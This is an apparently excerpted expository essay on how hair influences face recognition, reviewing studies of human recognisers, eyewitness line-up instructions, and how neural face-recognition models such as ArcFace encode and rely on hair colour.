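Abudarham, Shkiller and Yovel (2019) found in *Critical features for face recognition* that the features people use to match strangers, including hair, also matter for recognising familiar faces, even though people have seen those faces with different haircuts. They replaced one feature after another in photographs of ten male American celebrities. Recognition collapsed after four or five critical features had changed. Replacing non-critical features caused a slower and smaller decline. In *Same critical features are used for identification of familiarized and unfamiliar faces*, Abudarham and Yovel extended the finding to faces that people had become familiar with.

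*Developmental prosopagnosics and super recognizers rely on the same facial features* (Abudarham, Bate and colleagues, 2021) reports that replacing the hair had a larger effect than any other replacement in the celebrity experiments. The evidence is that recognition declined more slowly when hair was replaced last than when it was replaced earlier. This is better evidence about hair than the 2016 experiment, because it partly separates hair from the other critical features, but it still concerns a whole head of hair and not its colour alone.

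A separate thesis, *Facial creation*, also replaced features in the faces of celebrities and of lecturers the participants knew, at first one at a time. Eyes and hair again mattered a great deal, but eyebrows were among the least important features, whereas the Tel Aviv group counts eyebrow thickness as critical. The two research groups therefore agree more about hair than about the full list of critical features. The hair result is also hard to reconcile with theories in which people ignore the hair of faces they know. *New perspective on face learning* raises the same difficulty about simple changes of appearance in general.

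Abudarham and colleagues then asked whether people at the extremes of ability use different features. They tested 33 super-recognisers, people with exceptional face memory, and 36 people of ordinary ability on the same ten celebrities. About half of each group saw faces with critical features replaced, and the rest saw faces with non-critical features replaced. Everyone saw the most altered version of each face first and the original last. A celebrity counted only if the participant could recognise the original.

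The critical replacements always followed the same order: lips, hair, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrows. When only the lips had changed, the two groups did not differ significantly. Super-recognisers did clearly better when the hair had also changed, with or without a change of eye colour. After four or five replacements, both groups recognised hardly anyone.

The gap between the groups opened when the hair changed, and Abudarham and colleagues conclude that hair changes affect super-recognisers less. They may be right, but every face with new hair also had new lips, so super-recognisers might instead cope better with any two changes. Telling these explanations apart would require a face in which only the hair changed.

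Even if super-recognisers do rely less on hair, other people might not improve by doing the same. Super-recognisers may get more information from the rest of the face, which would make them less likely to be misled by a hairstyle. Someone who gets less information from the eyes and mouth would not get more by ignoring the hair.

People with developmental prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces, are known to rely heavily on hair, and this can be sensible. If the rest of the face gives them a likelihood ratio near 1, the result of the formula for combining it with hair depends almost entirely on the hair, even if hair is no more informative to them than to anyone else.

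Because of this reliance, Abudarham and colleagues left the hair unchanged when they compared 19 people with prosopagnosia, 20 other super-recognisers and 27 people of ordinary ability. They replaced either the four remaining critical features or four non-critical ones, and participants judged pairs of pictures side by side. All three groups rated the faces with critical replacements as looking more like a different person, so a face can look like someone else's even when the hair stays the same. Because the hair never varied, the experiment can't show whether the groups weigh hair differently. The super-recognisers also judged the faces with four non-critical replacements to be different people, which is another reason to doubt a sharp line between the two kinds of feature.

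### The outside of the head

Much older experiments hid parts of the face instead of replacing them. In *Identification of familiar and unfamiliar faces from internal and external features*, Ellis, Shepherd and Davies (1979) masked photographs so that viewers saw either the eyes, nose and mouth or the hair and the outline of the head.

In the first experiment, 69 students tried to name 30 famous men. In the second, 54 residents of Aberdeen looked at 15 strangers for six seconds each, and about 15 minutes later tried to pick them out from among 15 others. The third repeated this procedure with the famous men and 48 new participants. In the last two experiments, a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect.

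| Task | Whole face | Outer half | Inner half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming famous men | about 80% | about 30% | about 50% |
| Recognising strangers seen once | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Recognising famous men seen earlier | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The inner and outer features of the face were equally useful for recognising strangers, but the inner features were more useful for recognising famous men. In the third experiment, the inner features of famous men were as useful as the whole face. Ellis and colleagues suggest that people look at the inner features of those they see often to read their mood, and so remember these features better.

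The averages hide large differences between faces. All 23 students who saw only the outer half of Prince Charles's picture recognised him, compared with 15 of the 23 who saw only the inner half. For the politician David Steel, 15 recognised the outer half and 1 the inner half. For Harold Wilson, a former prime minister, 5 recognised the outer half and all 23 the inner half. A single weight for hair would not describe any of these cases well. Outer features, like hair colour, are more useful for recognition when they are unusual.

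In the experiment with strangers, participants saw the same photographs at both stages, with parts masked the second time. The hair therefore never changed, and the outer half included more than hair. The scores measure how useful the outside of the head is for recognition when it stays the same.

In *The Significance of Hair for Face Recognition*, Toseeb, Keeble and Bryant (2012) had participants learn faces with or without visible hair, then try to recognise them either in the same state or in the other one. Participants did equally well with and without hair when the state stayed the same, but substantially worse when hair was added or removed.

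Toseeb and colleagues take this as evidence that people perceive a face as a whole rather than as separate features. Other findings support this view. *The Muslim Headscarf and Face Perception* describes how the top half of a very familiar face looks like a new person when it is joined to the bottom half of an unfamiliar one. If hair works the same way, a new hairstyle can make the eyes and mouth look different too, and people may be unable to discount the hair just by deciding to. The experiment also has a simpler possible explanation, that any large difference between the picture people learn and the picture they see later makes recognition harder.

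The best-known illustration is an image that Sinha and Poggio published in 1996. It gives two men Bill Clinton's eyes, nose and mouth, but one of them has the hair and head outline of Al Gore, his vice president. The pair look like Clinton and Gore, and *Relative Contributions of Internal and External Features to Face Recognition* (Jarudi and Sinha, 2003) points out that most people don't notice the shared features. The image shows that the outside of the head can override the inside, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect, and viewers who recognise Clinton may also expect to see Gore beside him.

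Jarudi and Sinha measured the effect using colour photographs of 24 celebrities. Thirty participants were split into four groups. One group saw whole faces, one saw only the outer features, one saw only the inner features in their normal positions, and one saw the inner features lined up in a row. Each group started with very blurred pictures and worked towards sharp ones.

With sharp pictures, the inner features were more useful than the outer ones, which led to recognition less than 40% of the time. The outer features became more useful when the resolution fell below about 3.5 cycles between the eyes, which is enough to show only three or four alternations of light and dark across that distance. At the heaviest levels of blur for which Jarudi and Sinha compare the groups, nobody recognised anyone from the inner features alone. Hair covers a larger area than an eye or a mouth, so more of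 its appearance survives blurring. It can therefore be reasonable to rely more on hair in a poor surveillance image, for the same reason as in prosopagnosia.

Whole faces were far easier to recognise than inner or outer features alone. At three cycles between the eyes, participants still recognised more than 80% of whole faces, well above the combined score for the two parts shown separately. Jarudi and Sinha infer that people use the position of the eyes, nose and mouth relative to the hair and jaw. If so, hair matters partly because it frames the face. A fringe or a shaved head changes the shape of that frame but dye doesn't, which is another reason not to apply results about whole hairstyles directly to hair colour.

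Newborn babies have poor eyesight and also seem to rely on the outside of the head to recognise people. Jarudi and Sinha cite an experiment in which four-day-old babies could tell their mother from a stranger, but not when both women wore scarves around their heads. So people may start using hair to recognise others before they could have learned how often it changes.

### Stable across views, but not across years

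Abudarham and Yovel suggest that some features are critical because people rely on those that stay the same across different pictures of one person and ignore those that vary. To test this, they asked 60 people to compare the features of two men's faces. In some pairs both men faced the camera, and in others one was turned partly to the side. When one man was turned, agreement fell most for jaw width, chin shape, face proportion, nose shape and nose size, which all had low agreement to begin with. It fell little or not at all for eye shape, eye colour and eyebrow thickness. In their later paper, Abudarham and colleagues include hair among the features that people can easily match across views.

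Turning one's head doesn't change the colour of one's hair, so it is no surprise that hair does well in this test. The test covers only one source of within-person variation. In the Gaussian model from the last section, the within-person variance of a cue can be split into a part that comes from the view and a part that comes from the passage of time, if the two are independent:

$$\sigma_w^2=\sigma_{\text{view}}^2+\sigma_{\text{time}}^2$$

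If $\sigma_w$ is 1 for pictures taken on the same day and 3 for pictures taken years apart, the difference of 4 in the earlier example is fairly strong evidence of two people in the first case and practically none in the second. Comparing head views cannot reveal this increase in $\sigma_w$, because all of it comes from $\sigma_{\text{time}}$.

Jaw width is hard to judge when the head turns, which is why it did badly in the test, but an adult's jaw width changes little in ten years. The jaw could well be a better guide than hair when comparing two frontal passport photographs taken a decade apart, while hair could be better when comparing two frames of a video in which somebody turns their head. Abudarham and Yovel suggest that critical features may stay constant under most changes of appearance, and they mention ageing and weight among the changes a recogniser has to tolerate. But they tested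 only changes in head view and left the rest to future studies.

This gap affects whether people's habits can serve as a standard for machines, and the Tel Aviv group has since shown its altered faces to neural networks. If people relied on certain features because these stay constant, that would be a reason for machines to rely on them too. For hair, that reason holds when the head turns but not when the hair is dyed. People clearly use hair as evidence of identity, but that doesn't show they should when months or years separate the pictures. They may already give hair less weight when they know it has had time to change. Abudarham and Yovel's experiments can't show whether they do, because the experiments didn't vary how much time participants believed had passed between two photographs.

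## How familiarity, training and official rules change the weight given to hair

How much weight someone should give hair depends partly on what they know besides the two photographs. A friend of the woman who went from brown hair to blonde may have watched her dye it. A border officer has never met her but compares faces with photographs all day. A police force has to decide what to tell witnesses about hair before anyone knows who committed the crime. Each could reasonably give hair a different weight, so there is no single human criterion for a machine to match.

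### What friends learn from seeing someone change

Jenkins and colleagues (2011) asked people to sort photographs of two individuals into one pile for each person. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2020) report in *Computational insights into human perceptual expertise for familiar and unfamiliar face recognition* that participants who knew the faces made two piles, and those who didn't made seven on average. The second group often split one person's photographs between several piles (false non-matches, in the terms used for machines) but rarely put two people in the same pile (false matches).

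The number of piles shows that people who don't know a face tend to mistake variation in one person's appearance for differences between people. But the photographs differed in many ways at once, so we can't tell from this result how much of the confusion came from hair.

People can also learn faces by sorting pictures of them. In *Event-related potentials reveal the development of stable face representations from natural variability* (Andrews, Burton and Schweinberger, 2017), participants sorted varied pictures of two people into two piles and matched those faces better afterwards. They learned the faces incidentally, without being taught which differences to ignore.

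Kramer, Young and Burton (2018), in *Understanding face familiarity*, attribute such learning to seeing a face in a range of conditions. They print five photographs of the actor Hugh Jackman that differ in age, hairstyle, lighting and other ways. Anyone who knows his face recognises him in all five, because they have learned how it varies. Kramer and colleagues treat this variation as information about the person, because each face varies partly in its own way. Older research treated it as noise and tried to remove it by photographing everyone in the same way.

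They tested the idea with a computer model trained on 4,154 photographs of 335 people, mostly celebrities, from Google image searches. The number of photographs of each person represented how familiar that person was. The model had one photograph each of 161 people, 159 of the most familiar person, and an average of about 22 of each of the others. The photographs showed the whole head, so the model could use hair.

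The model first compresses each picture into 335 numbers, using the main directions in which the pictures vary. It then applies linear discriminant analysis, which looks for combinations of those numbers that differ a lot between people and little between pictures of one person. For a combination with weights $v$, the method maximises

$$J(v)=\frac{v^{\top}S_b\,v}{v^{\top}S_w\,v}$$

where $S_b$ describes the variation between people and $S_w$ the variation within them. For a single measurement, $J$ is just $\sigma_b^2/\sigma_w^2$. In the earlier one-number model of hair colour, with $\sigma_b = 3$, it is 9 when $\sigma_w$ is 1 and only 1 when $\sigma_w$ is 3. As in Prince and Elder's method, changes of hair in the training pictures therefore lower the weight of hair colour.

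The more pictures of a person the model had been given, the better it recognised new ones. Familiarity also improved its recognition from the inner features of the face more than from the outer ones, as Ellis and colleagues had found in people. A likely reason is that celebrities' hair varies more between photographs than their eyes and noses do, although hair wasn't tested on its own.

Linear discriminant analysis in its standard form has one limitation as a model of friendship. It pools the within-person variation of everybody it is trained on into one $S_w$, and the 161 people with a single picture add nothing to it. Friends can do something more specific, which is to learn how often one particular person's hair changes. A simple way to write this is

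$$s=\frac{a\,m+k}{a+n}$$

Here $s$ is the chance, as before, that the person's hair colour is the same in both images. The viewer has met this person $n$ times and found the hair the same colour as in the first picture $k$ times. The average constancy of other people's hair is $m$, and $a$ is the number of meetings that this general knowledge is worth. With $m = 0.9$, $a = 10$ and the invented population in which two strangers match with probability 0.34, the likelihood ratios are:

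| What the viewer has seen | $s$ | Match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the first picture | 0.90 | 2.6 | 0.15 |
| 10 meetings, same colour every time | 0.95 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| 10 meetings, same colour 4 times | 0.65 | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| 40 meetings, same colour 16 times | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.76 |

The formula assumes that meetings are independent, which they aren't if someone dyes their hair once and keeps the new colour. But it still shows that familiarity doesn't always lower the weight given to hair. If a friend's hair colour has never changed, a different colour is stronger evidence of a different person than it would be for a stranger.

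Friends also know which hair colours to expect. Suppose the woman has been blonde for about half the time her friend has known her, and 20% of people are blonde. For the friend, blonde hair in a new photograph is then evidence that it shows her, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. For a border officer who has only the old picture of her with brown hair, the same blonde hair is evidence that the new photograph shows someone else.

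### Does each face have to be learned from scratch?

How much a viewer can learn about one face from other faces is disputed. In the formula, the dispute is over the size of $a$. If 4 of 10 meetings matched, someone with $a = 1$ would put $s$ at 0.45, close to the 0.4 they observed for this person, while someone with $a = 100$ would still put it at 0.85.

Kramer and colleagues lean towards a small $a$. They cite experiments in which training helped people with the faces they had practised on but not with others. In their model, the benefits of familiarity were also largely, though not entirely, specific to each person.

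Young and Burton (2018) went further and argued that people are experts only at recognising faces they know. Part of their evidence is Megreya and Burton (2006), who found that how well people matched unfamiliar faces correlated only weakly with how well they matched familiar ones (0.28, not significant), but much more strongly with how well they matched familiar faces shown upside down (0.67). This suggests that people handle a stranger's face more like a pattern than like a face. However, the weak correlation might also arise because almost everybody is good at matching familiar faces, which would leave little variation in ability to correlate with anything.

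Two replies to Young and Burton defend a broader view of expertise. Sunday and Gauthier (2018) object that unfamiliar faces should be compared with ordinary objects, and that expertise depends on how far a skill has developed, not on whether performance is high. Rossion (2018) points out that people with prosopagnosia do much worse than others with unfamiliar faces, so most people must have a skill that those with prosopagnosia lack. He suggests that the advantage for familiar faces may come from what people know and feel about someone rather than how they see the face.

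Blauch and colleagues tested this with three versions of a neural network. The first had no training, the second was trained to recognise objects in 584 categories, and the third was trained on faces, using about as many images as the second. They then tested how well each version could tell whether two photographs of unfamiliar people showed the same person. Only training on faces helped substantially, and it helped more when the training included more people. This is hard to explain if nearly all the ways a face varies are unique to that person.

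The researchers then made the new people familiar by training each network on other photographs of them. Performance rose sharply, but it came near the maximum only in networks with extensive earlier training on faces. In those networks, the benefit appeared only in the final output, which assigns probabilities to the people the network has been trained to identify. The earlier layers' description of the face did not need to change.

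If people work in a similar way, getting to know the woman changes what her friend concludes from her hair, but not how clearly the friend sees it. That would also fit Abudarham and colleagues' finding that people use the same critical features for familiar and unfamiliar faces, since they can keep using a feature while giving it different weight for different faces.

Blauch and colleagues also argue that the model of Kramer and colleagues does worse than people do on unfamiliar faces, and so exaggerates how much viewers must learn afresh about each person. Their objection seems right about the model, but it leaves open how much general learning covers hair. A viewer can learn from other people that lighting changes every face in similar ways and that hair is easy to dye, but has to learn about a particular woman to know whether she dyes hers.

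### People whose looks rarely change

If viewers learn to rely on lasting cues by seeing a person's looks vary, they should learn less from seeing someone whose looks stay the same. Christel Devue's research group has tested this with actors, some of whom change their looks far more than others. Devue et al. (2021), in *A cost-efficient face learning mechanism*, give Tom Cruise as an example of a stable appearance. In three experiments, they found that viewers recognise stable faces more easily early on but don't improve much with further exposure. Actors who change their looks are harder to recognise at first, but viewers then form a more detailed idea of their faces.

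Devue et al. explain this by the effort it takes to learn a face. Viewers start with large, coarse information, such as hair. While that is enough to recognise someone, they have little reason to learn more. Once it stops being reliable, they rely more on the details of the face and the distances between them.

Devue and de Sena (2023) likewise found an overall advantage for famous faces with a stable appearance, which came from the early stages of learning. They also found signs that people remember the most typical look of the outer parts of a face as part of the whole. A person's characteristic hair can therefore remain useful for recognition even to people who know them well.

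Famous actors are a realistic test, but their hairstyles aren't randomly assigned, so an actor who keeps one look may also have a more distinctive face or play more similar roles. *New perspective on face learning* therefore adds evidence from faces that participants learned during the study. When other conditions were equal, people encoded faces with a stable appearance more coarsely than faces with a variable one. The paper also proposes that good recognisers refine what they know when someone's looks keep changing, while poor recognisers keep relying on coarse features.

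Other laboratory studies found that people learn a new face better from more varied pictures, which seems to contradict the early advantage of stable looks. *The role of variability in appearance, exposure and learning procedure*, a preprint from 2025, suggests that a stable look helps viewers form a first impression and that variation later makes it more precise. The preprint also notes that changes in appearance disrupt recognition however familiar the face is. Friends are therefore better than strangers at allowing for new hair, but it can still disrupt their recognition.

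The coarse strategy is often reasonable. In the table above, the case for relying on hair is strongest when its colour has stayed the same across ten meetings. The strategy works less well when someone changes a lifelong hairstyle, because viewers who relied on the hair have learned less about the rest of the face.

### People who compare faces for a living

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people often make mistakes when matching unfamiliar faces, even in good, recent photographs, and passport officers are typically no better at it than anyone else. Working as a passport officer is therefore no evidence that someone gives hair the right weight.

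Practice may help officers so little because their experience with faces differs from a friend's. Kramer and colleagues trained their model on pictures that were all labelled with the right name, which they compare to everyday life, where people usually know whom they are talking to. An officer sees thousands of faces but gets no such confirmation for most of them, and may never find out about wrongly accepting an impostor. The officer therefore has few chances to learn how often real travellers' hair differs from their passport photos.

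A trained examiner comparing photographs on a screen can look for cues that last longer than hair colour, an option a hurried officer lacks. Dye doesn't alter the shape of an ear or the position of a scar, although long hair can hide both. Suppose two photographs show a mark in the same place, 1% of people have such a mark, and it is still visible in 90% of later pictures. The match has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.01 = 90. If different hair has a ratio of 0.15 and the two cues are independent, the combined ratio is 13.5, which still clearly favours the photographs showing the same person.

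In this example, the examiner reaches the right answer without giving hair less weight, because the mark is much stronger evidence. Teaching people to find better cues may therefore protect them from being misled by dyed hair just as well as teaching them to distrust hair. This approach works only if the image is sharp enough to show the mark.

Most face recognition systems are more fairly compared with an officer or examiner than with a friend. According to the encyclopedia, automatic systems usually do work that would otherwise fall to someone who doesn't know the face, and it is unclear how they would compare with people who do. A passport gate with one old photograph has no information about how often the traveller changes her hair. A phone that scans its owner's face every day is closer to a friend's position, if it keeps and uses those scans.

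### Telling witnesses that hair may have changed

In police line-ups, officials have tried to use instructions to change how much weight witnesses give to hair. A witness looks at a suspect among several fillers, who are people the police know to be innocent. In experiments, participants watch a filmed crime and then see a line-up. Some of these line-ups leave out the culprit, because a real suspect may be innocent.

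Small changes in appearance made people much worse at identifying a target in these experiments. Jordan, Scott and Thomson (2023), in *Appearances can be deceiving*, gave 350 people four line-ups each. When the target had shorter hair, no stubble and different clothes, participants made fewer correct identifications and were less confident in the correct ones they made. Deakin University's *Think you could pick a criminal suspect out of a lineup* reports a 50% drop in correct identifications. The three changes always occurred together, so the result can't be attributed to hair alone. Two earlier studies that Jordan and colleagues describe come closer to testing hair alone. One had a woman wear her long hair down or pulled back, and the other changed a man's facial hair and slightly altered the hair on his head. Both found fewer correct identifications.

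In its 1999 guide, the US National Institute of Justice instructed police to tell witnesses that people in the photographs may not look exactly as they did at the time of the incident, because "head and facial hair are subject to change" (quoted in Steblay, 2012, *Reduction of False Convictions through Improved Identification Procedures*).

The guide, the friend and the examiner all allow for hair to change. The friend knows whether this person's hair changes, and the examiner can check other parts of both pictures, but the witness has only a memory of a stranger and a general warning that hair can change. Jordan and colleagues point out that a witness often has to recognise the culprit before being able to tell that the culprit's hair is different. Until then, different hair could equally mean that the suspect is innocent.

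A simple model of the decision shows what a useful instruction would have to do. Suppose that a witness feels some degree of match between a face and the memory of the culprit, and picks the face if the match exceeds a threshold. Let the match for an innocent person follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the match for the culprit one with a higher mean and the same spread. With invented means and one face at a time, the results are:

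| Situation | Culprit's mean | Threshold | Picks culprit | Picks innocent person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair unchanged | 2.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Hair changed | 1.0 | 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Hair changed, witness discounts it | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 7% |
| Hair changed, witness lowers the threshold | 1.0 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |

Witnesses identify more culprits when they discount hair, but also when they simply become less demanding about what counts as a match. Only the second change leads them to accuse more innocent people, so experiments also need line-ups without the culprit to tell the two apart.

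Charman and Wells (2007), in *Eyewitness lineups*, ran the first test of the appearance-change instruction. They showed 289 people a film with four culprits, then four line-ups of six people. The culprits' appearance had changed by different amounts between the film and the line-ups. Only some participants heard the instruction, but all were told that the culprit might not be there. The instruction led to more false alarms and more picks of fillers, but didn't help participants identify more culprits. It didn't improve decisions for any of the four. Participants who heard it were also slower and less confident.

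Charman and Wells offer two explanations. Witnesses may lower their threshold for choosing, as in the last row of the table, or the faces may come to seem more like the remembered one. Kieckhaefer, Cahill and Ross call the second process "mental mutation" in *Understanding the processes behind the Appearance Change Instruction*. A witness who imagines each face with different hair can come to see several innocent people as more like the culprit. Either process could lead to more mistakes without more correct answers, because a six-person line-up contains more fillers than culprits. If the culprit's new hair makes him a poor match, a witness who has become readier to choose may well choose somebody else.

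Steblay's results were more favourable to the instruction. Participants watched a 30-second film of a purse-snatching that showed the thief's face clearly for 10 seconds. In an experiment with 504 people, the thief's line-up photograph showed his hair combed back off his forehead. Among those who saw a line-up containing him, 11% picked him out with the instruction and 4% without it. The instruction had no significant effect when he was absent from the line-up. In a second experiment with 198 people, his photograph showed a hairstyle closer to the one in the film, and the instruction made no significant difference.

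Steblay concludes that the instruction may help and is unlikely to hurt, but the evidence for a benefit is weak. The comparison included 230 people, so if the two groups were equal in size, they differed by about eight correct identifications. In the summary, Steblay describes the rate with the instruction as four times the rate without it, but 11% is less than three times 4%. When Steblay replaced the photograph with one showing the more similar hairstyle, about half the participants in a pilot test identified the thief. If the hairstyle caused most of that difference, the instruction offset only a small part of its effect. The two photographs may also have differed in other ways.

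Steblay's two experiments also suggest that the appearance-change instruction helps only when appearance has changed a lot, but Molinaro, Arndorfer and Charman (2013), in *Appearance-Change Instruction Effects on Eyewitness Lineup Identification Accuracy*, found that its effects did not depend on the amount of change. Steblay ran the two experiments about a year apart and did not randomly assign participants between them, so they are a weaker test of whether the amount of change matters.

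Later work has mostly counted against the instruction. Charman, Shambaugh and Cahill (2022), in *The Ability to Infer Witness Accuracy From High-Confidence Lineup Identifications*, found that both the instruction and a change in appearance make a witness's high confidence a poorer sign of accuracy. Lockamyeir and Carlson (2024), in *Mock Jurors’ Evaluations of Eyewitness Identification Evidence Based on Appearance Change*, describe recent research as showing that the instruction harms accuracy. In their study, mock jurors thought a suspect less likely to be guilty if his appearance had changed since the crime, but this caution disappeared when the witness had received the instruction. Hearing an expert explain the research reduced their trust in the instruction but did not remove it. The instruction may therefore lead jurors to trust an identification more, even though it makes identifications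 less reliable.

These studies leave open the possibility that people can learn to discount hair. The instruction tells witnesses that hair can change, which most presumably know, but not which other cues to use or how much to trust them. Witnesses may also be unable to follow it, if Toseeb and colleagues are right that people perceive a face as a whole. The sorting experiments are more encouraging, but participants saw many pictures of the same face, whereas a witness usually sees the culprit once.

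Police can also change the line-up instead of the instruction. *Testing encoding specificity and the diagnostic feature-detection theory of eyewitness identification* considers a culprit whose hood hid the outer parts of his face, and recommends that everybody in the line-up wear one. According to diagnostic feature-detection theory, witnesses who see all the faces together discount the features the faces share and attend to those that differ. By the same reasoning, if all six people in a line-up have similar hair, it gives the witness no reason to prefer one of them, whether or not the witness knows how easily hair changes. But if their hair differs from the culprit's, all six may look unlike him and the witness may pick nobody. Jordan and colleagues found that showing the faces together did not make up for the accuracy lost when the target's appearance changed, and neither did showing them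 one at a time.

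## How hair enters a face-recognition model

Police can warn a witness that hair changes, even if the warning does little good, but a neural network gets no such warning. How much it relies on hair depends on the pixels it receives and on the photographs its developers used to train it.

### Hair inside the crop

A standard face crop includes a lot of hair. For *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues measured how much of the crop scalp hair fills, mainly in MORPH, a collection of police booking photographs. White women's hair most often filled 40–50% of the crop, and African-American women's hair 10–50%. Men's hair mostly filled less than 20%, with a separate cluster of bald men at zero. At 45%, hair takes up about 5,600 of the crop's 12,544 pixels.

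Each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, so the network receives the colour of the hair as well as its outline. A looser crop would add the top of the head and any hair that falls below the chin. It would also add background and clothing, so hair could take up a larger or smaller share of the image. A tight crop probably removes little information about hair colour, because a strip of hair above the forehead shows whether it is brown or blonde. It removes more information about length.

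### What the training loss rewards

During training, the network has a reference direction for each person in the training set. The angle between an image's embedding and that direction measures how badly the image fits the person. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called the loss. For an image of person $y$, ArcFace's loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\gamma\cos(\theta_y+\delta)}}{e^{\gamma\cos(\theta_y+\delta)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{\gamma\cos\theta_j}}$$

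Here $\theta_y$ is the angle from the image to the right person's direction, and $\theta_j$ is the angle to person $j$'s direction. The scale $\gamma$ is commonly 64. The margin $\delta$, which ArcFace adds only to the right person's angle, is commonly 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The loss is close to zero when the image is much nearer to the right person than to anyone else.

Any cue that widens the gap between the right angle and the wrong ones lowers the loss, whether or not the cue will last. Suppose the training set contains the brown-haired woman and a blonde lookalike, and leave everybody else out of the sum. With invented angles, the loss for one photograph of the brown-haired woman is:

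| Network and photograph | Angle to her own direction | Angle to the lookalike's | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hair | 40° | 65° | 3.8 |
| Uses hair, her hair is brown | 40° | 75° | 0.001 |
| Uses hair, her hair is dyed blonde | 50° | 55° | 24 |

In the first row, the photograph is 25 degrees nearer to her own direction than to the lookalike's, but the margin still produces a loss of 3.8. Without the margin, the loss would be nearly zero, and training would do little to push the model towards another cue. Using hair removes the loss on her brown-haired photographs but adds a much larger loss on any blonde ones. With these numbers, using hair lowers the average loss across her training photographs as long as she is blonde in fewer than about 16% of them.

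A training set in which hair rarely changes therefore makes hair look more reliable than it is, and the method of Moghaddam and colleagues carries the same risk. In the four-colour population used earlier, suppose a network learned from people who keep their colour 99.9% of the time. If it then compared people who keep theirs 60% of the time, it would overstate the evidence from a colour mismatch by a factor of 400.

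It is uncertain how often a person's hair changes between pictures in real training sets. Developers collect many of the large sets from the web, where several pictures of a celebrity may come from one event. That would make hair seem a more reliable sign of identity than it is, but actors also change their hair for roles.

*A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* found that, at a false match rate of one in 1,000, ArcFace wrongly rejected 5.6% of genuine pairs with beards and 8.1% of those without, although a beard hides part of the face. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to use beards for recognition because men keep them for years. They make a similar suggestion about heavy make-up, which regular wearers may have on in every training picture. Balancing the training images for facial hair would be one way to reduce this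 reliance. But the beardless group presumably includes nearly all the women, whom ArcFace also recognised less well than men, so part of the gap may not be due to beards.

### Reading hair colour out of an embedding

One way to test whether an embedding retains information about hair is to train a second program, a classifier, to guess the hair colour from the embedding alone. The more often the classifier is right, the more decodable hair colour is from the embedding.

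In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) did this for 113 attributes, using FaceNet embeddings of 128 numbers and ArcFace embeddings of 512. They trained the classifier on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, with no person in both parts, so it could not succeed by remembering individuals. They report balanced accuracy, which for blond hair is the average of the classifier's accuracy on blond faces and its accuracy on all other faces, so guessing gives 50%. They also ran the classifier 100 times with random parts switched off, and gave separate results for the half of its answers that were most confident and consistent.

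The table shows some of the results for CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity images.

| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace | ArcFace, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey hair | 93.0% | 91.1% | 98.8% |
| Blond hair | 91.9% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Black hair | 83.7% | 81.5% | 94.3% |
| Brown hair | 76.5% | 75.9% | 88.3% |
| Big nose | 77.4% | 75.8% | 87.1% |
| Pointy nose | 71.7% | 69.3% | 78.9% |
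| Narrow eyes | 66.5% | 60.7% | 66.7% |

Developers want recognisers to be robust to changes in hair, beards and accessories, so Terhörst and colleagues were surprised that these were easier to predict than the shape of the eyes, nose and mouth. The labels may explain some of the difference. Abudarham and Yovel found that people agree much better about hair colour than about the size of a mouth, and no classifier can predict "big nose" well if the labellers disagreed about which noses are big.

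Terhörst and colleagues accept that when a classifier fails to read an attribute from a face embedding, the information may still be there, because the classifier may be too simple or have too few training examples. Using embeddings from the same ArcFace model, they identified blond hair with 90.1% accuracy on CelebA but only 71.7% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, which has about 13,000 images.

A successful reading is also ambiguous, because the classifier may infer hair colour from other features, such as sex, skin colour or make-up. If 95% of the blond people in a collection are women, and half of the others are, calling every woman blond and everyone else not blond gives a balanced accuracy of 72.5% without any information about hair.

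Even a perfect reading would not show reliance. Imagine that every embedding has length 1 and that one entry records hair colour, as $+\varepsilon$ for brown and $-\varepsilon$ for blonde. If $f$ and $f'$ are the remaining entries of two embeddings, their similarity score is

$$S=f\cdot f'\pm\varepsilon^2$$

with a plus when the hair matches and a minus when it differs. Dyeing the hair in one photograph then lowers the score by $2\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the drop is 0.005, and it will almost never change a decision. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the drop is 0.18, enough to take the woman's two photographs from 0.50 to 0.32 and below the threshold of 0.35 that *City Sentinel* uses. A classifier needs only the sign of the entry, so it reads the hair colour perfectly in both cases. Measuring reliance means changing the hair in a picture, keeping the rest fixed and comparing the scores.

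*Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions* (Manojlovska, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2025) describes in words the embeddings of two newer models, AdaFace and SwinFace. The researchers used CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers that can be compared. They replaced the part of CLIP that handles images with one of the face models, which they left unchanged, and trained the part that handles text to place each caption near the embedding of its picture. To read hair colour, they measured how similar an embedding was to a caption such as "blond hair". They also trained ordinary classifiers on the same embeddings.

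Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen face with the attribute gets a higher score than a randomly chosen face without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Hair colour | AdaFace, captions | AdaFace, classifier | SwinFace, captions | SwinFace, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Blond | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Brown | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
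| Grey | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Manojlovska and colleagues conclude that AdaFace discards much of this information and should be fairly robust to changes in it. But low decodability doesn't guarantee robustness, because the score can depend on information that the classifier failed to extract. The low figures are also suspect. The same kind of classifier distinguished women from men in AdaFace embeddings with an AUC of only 0.75, whereas Terhörst and colleagues predicted sex from ArcFace embeddings of CelebA images with 98% accuracy. A good recogniser probably wouldn't lose that much information about sex, so the fault may lie in the classifier or in how the images were prepared. SwinFace's high figures are easier to explain, because it was trained on attributes and expressions as well as identity.

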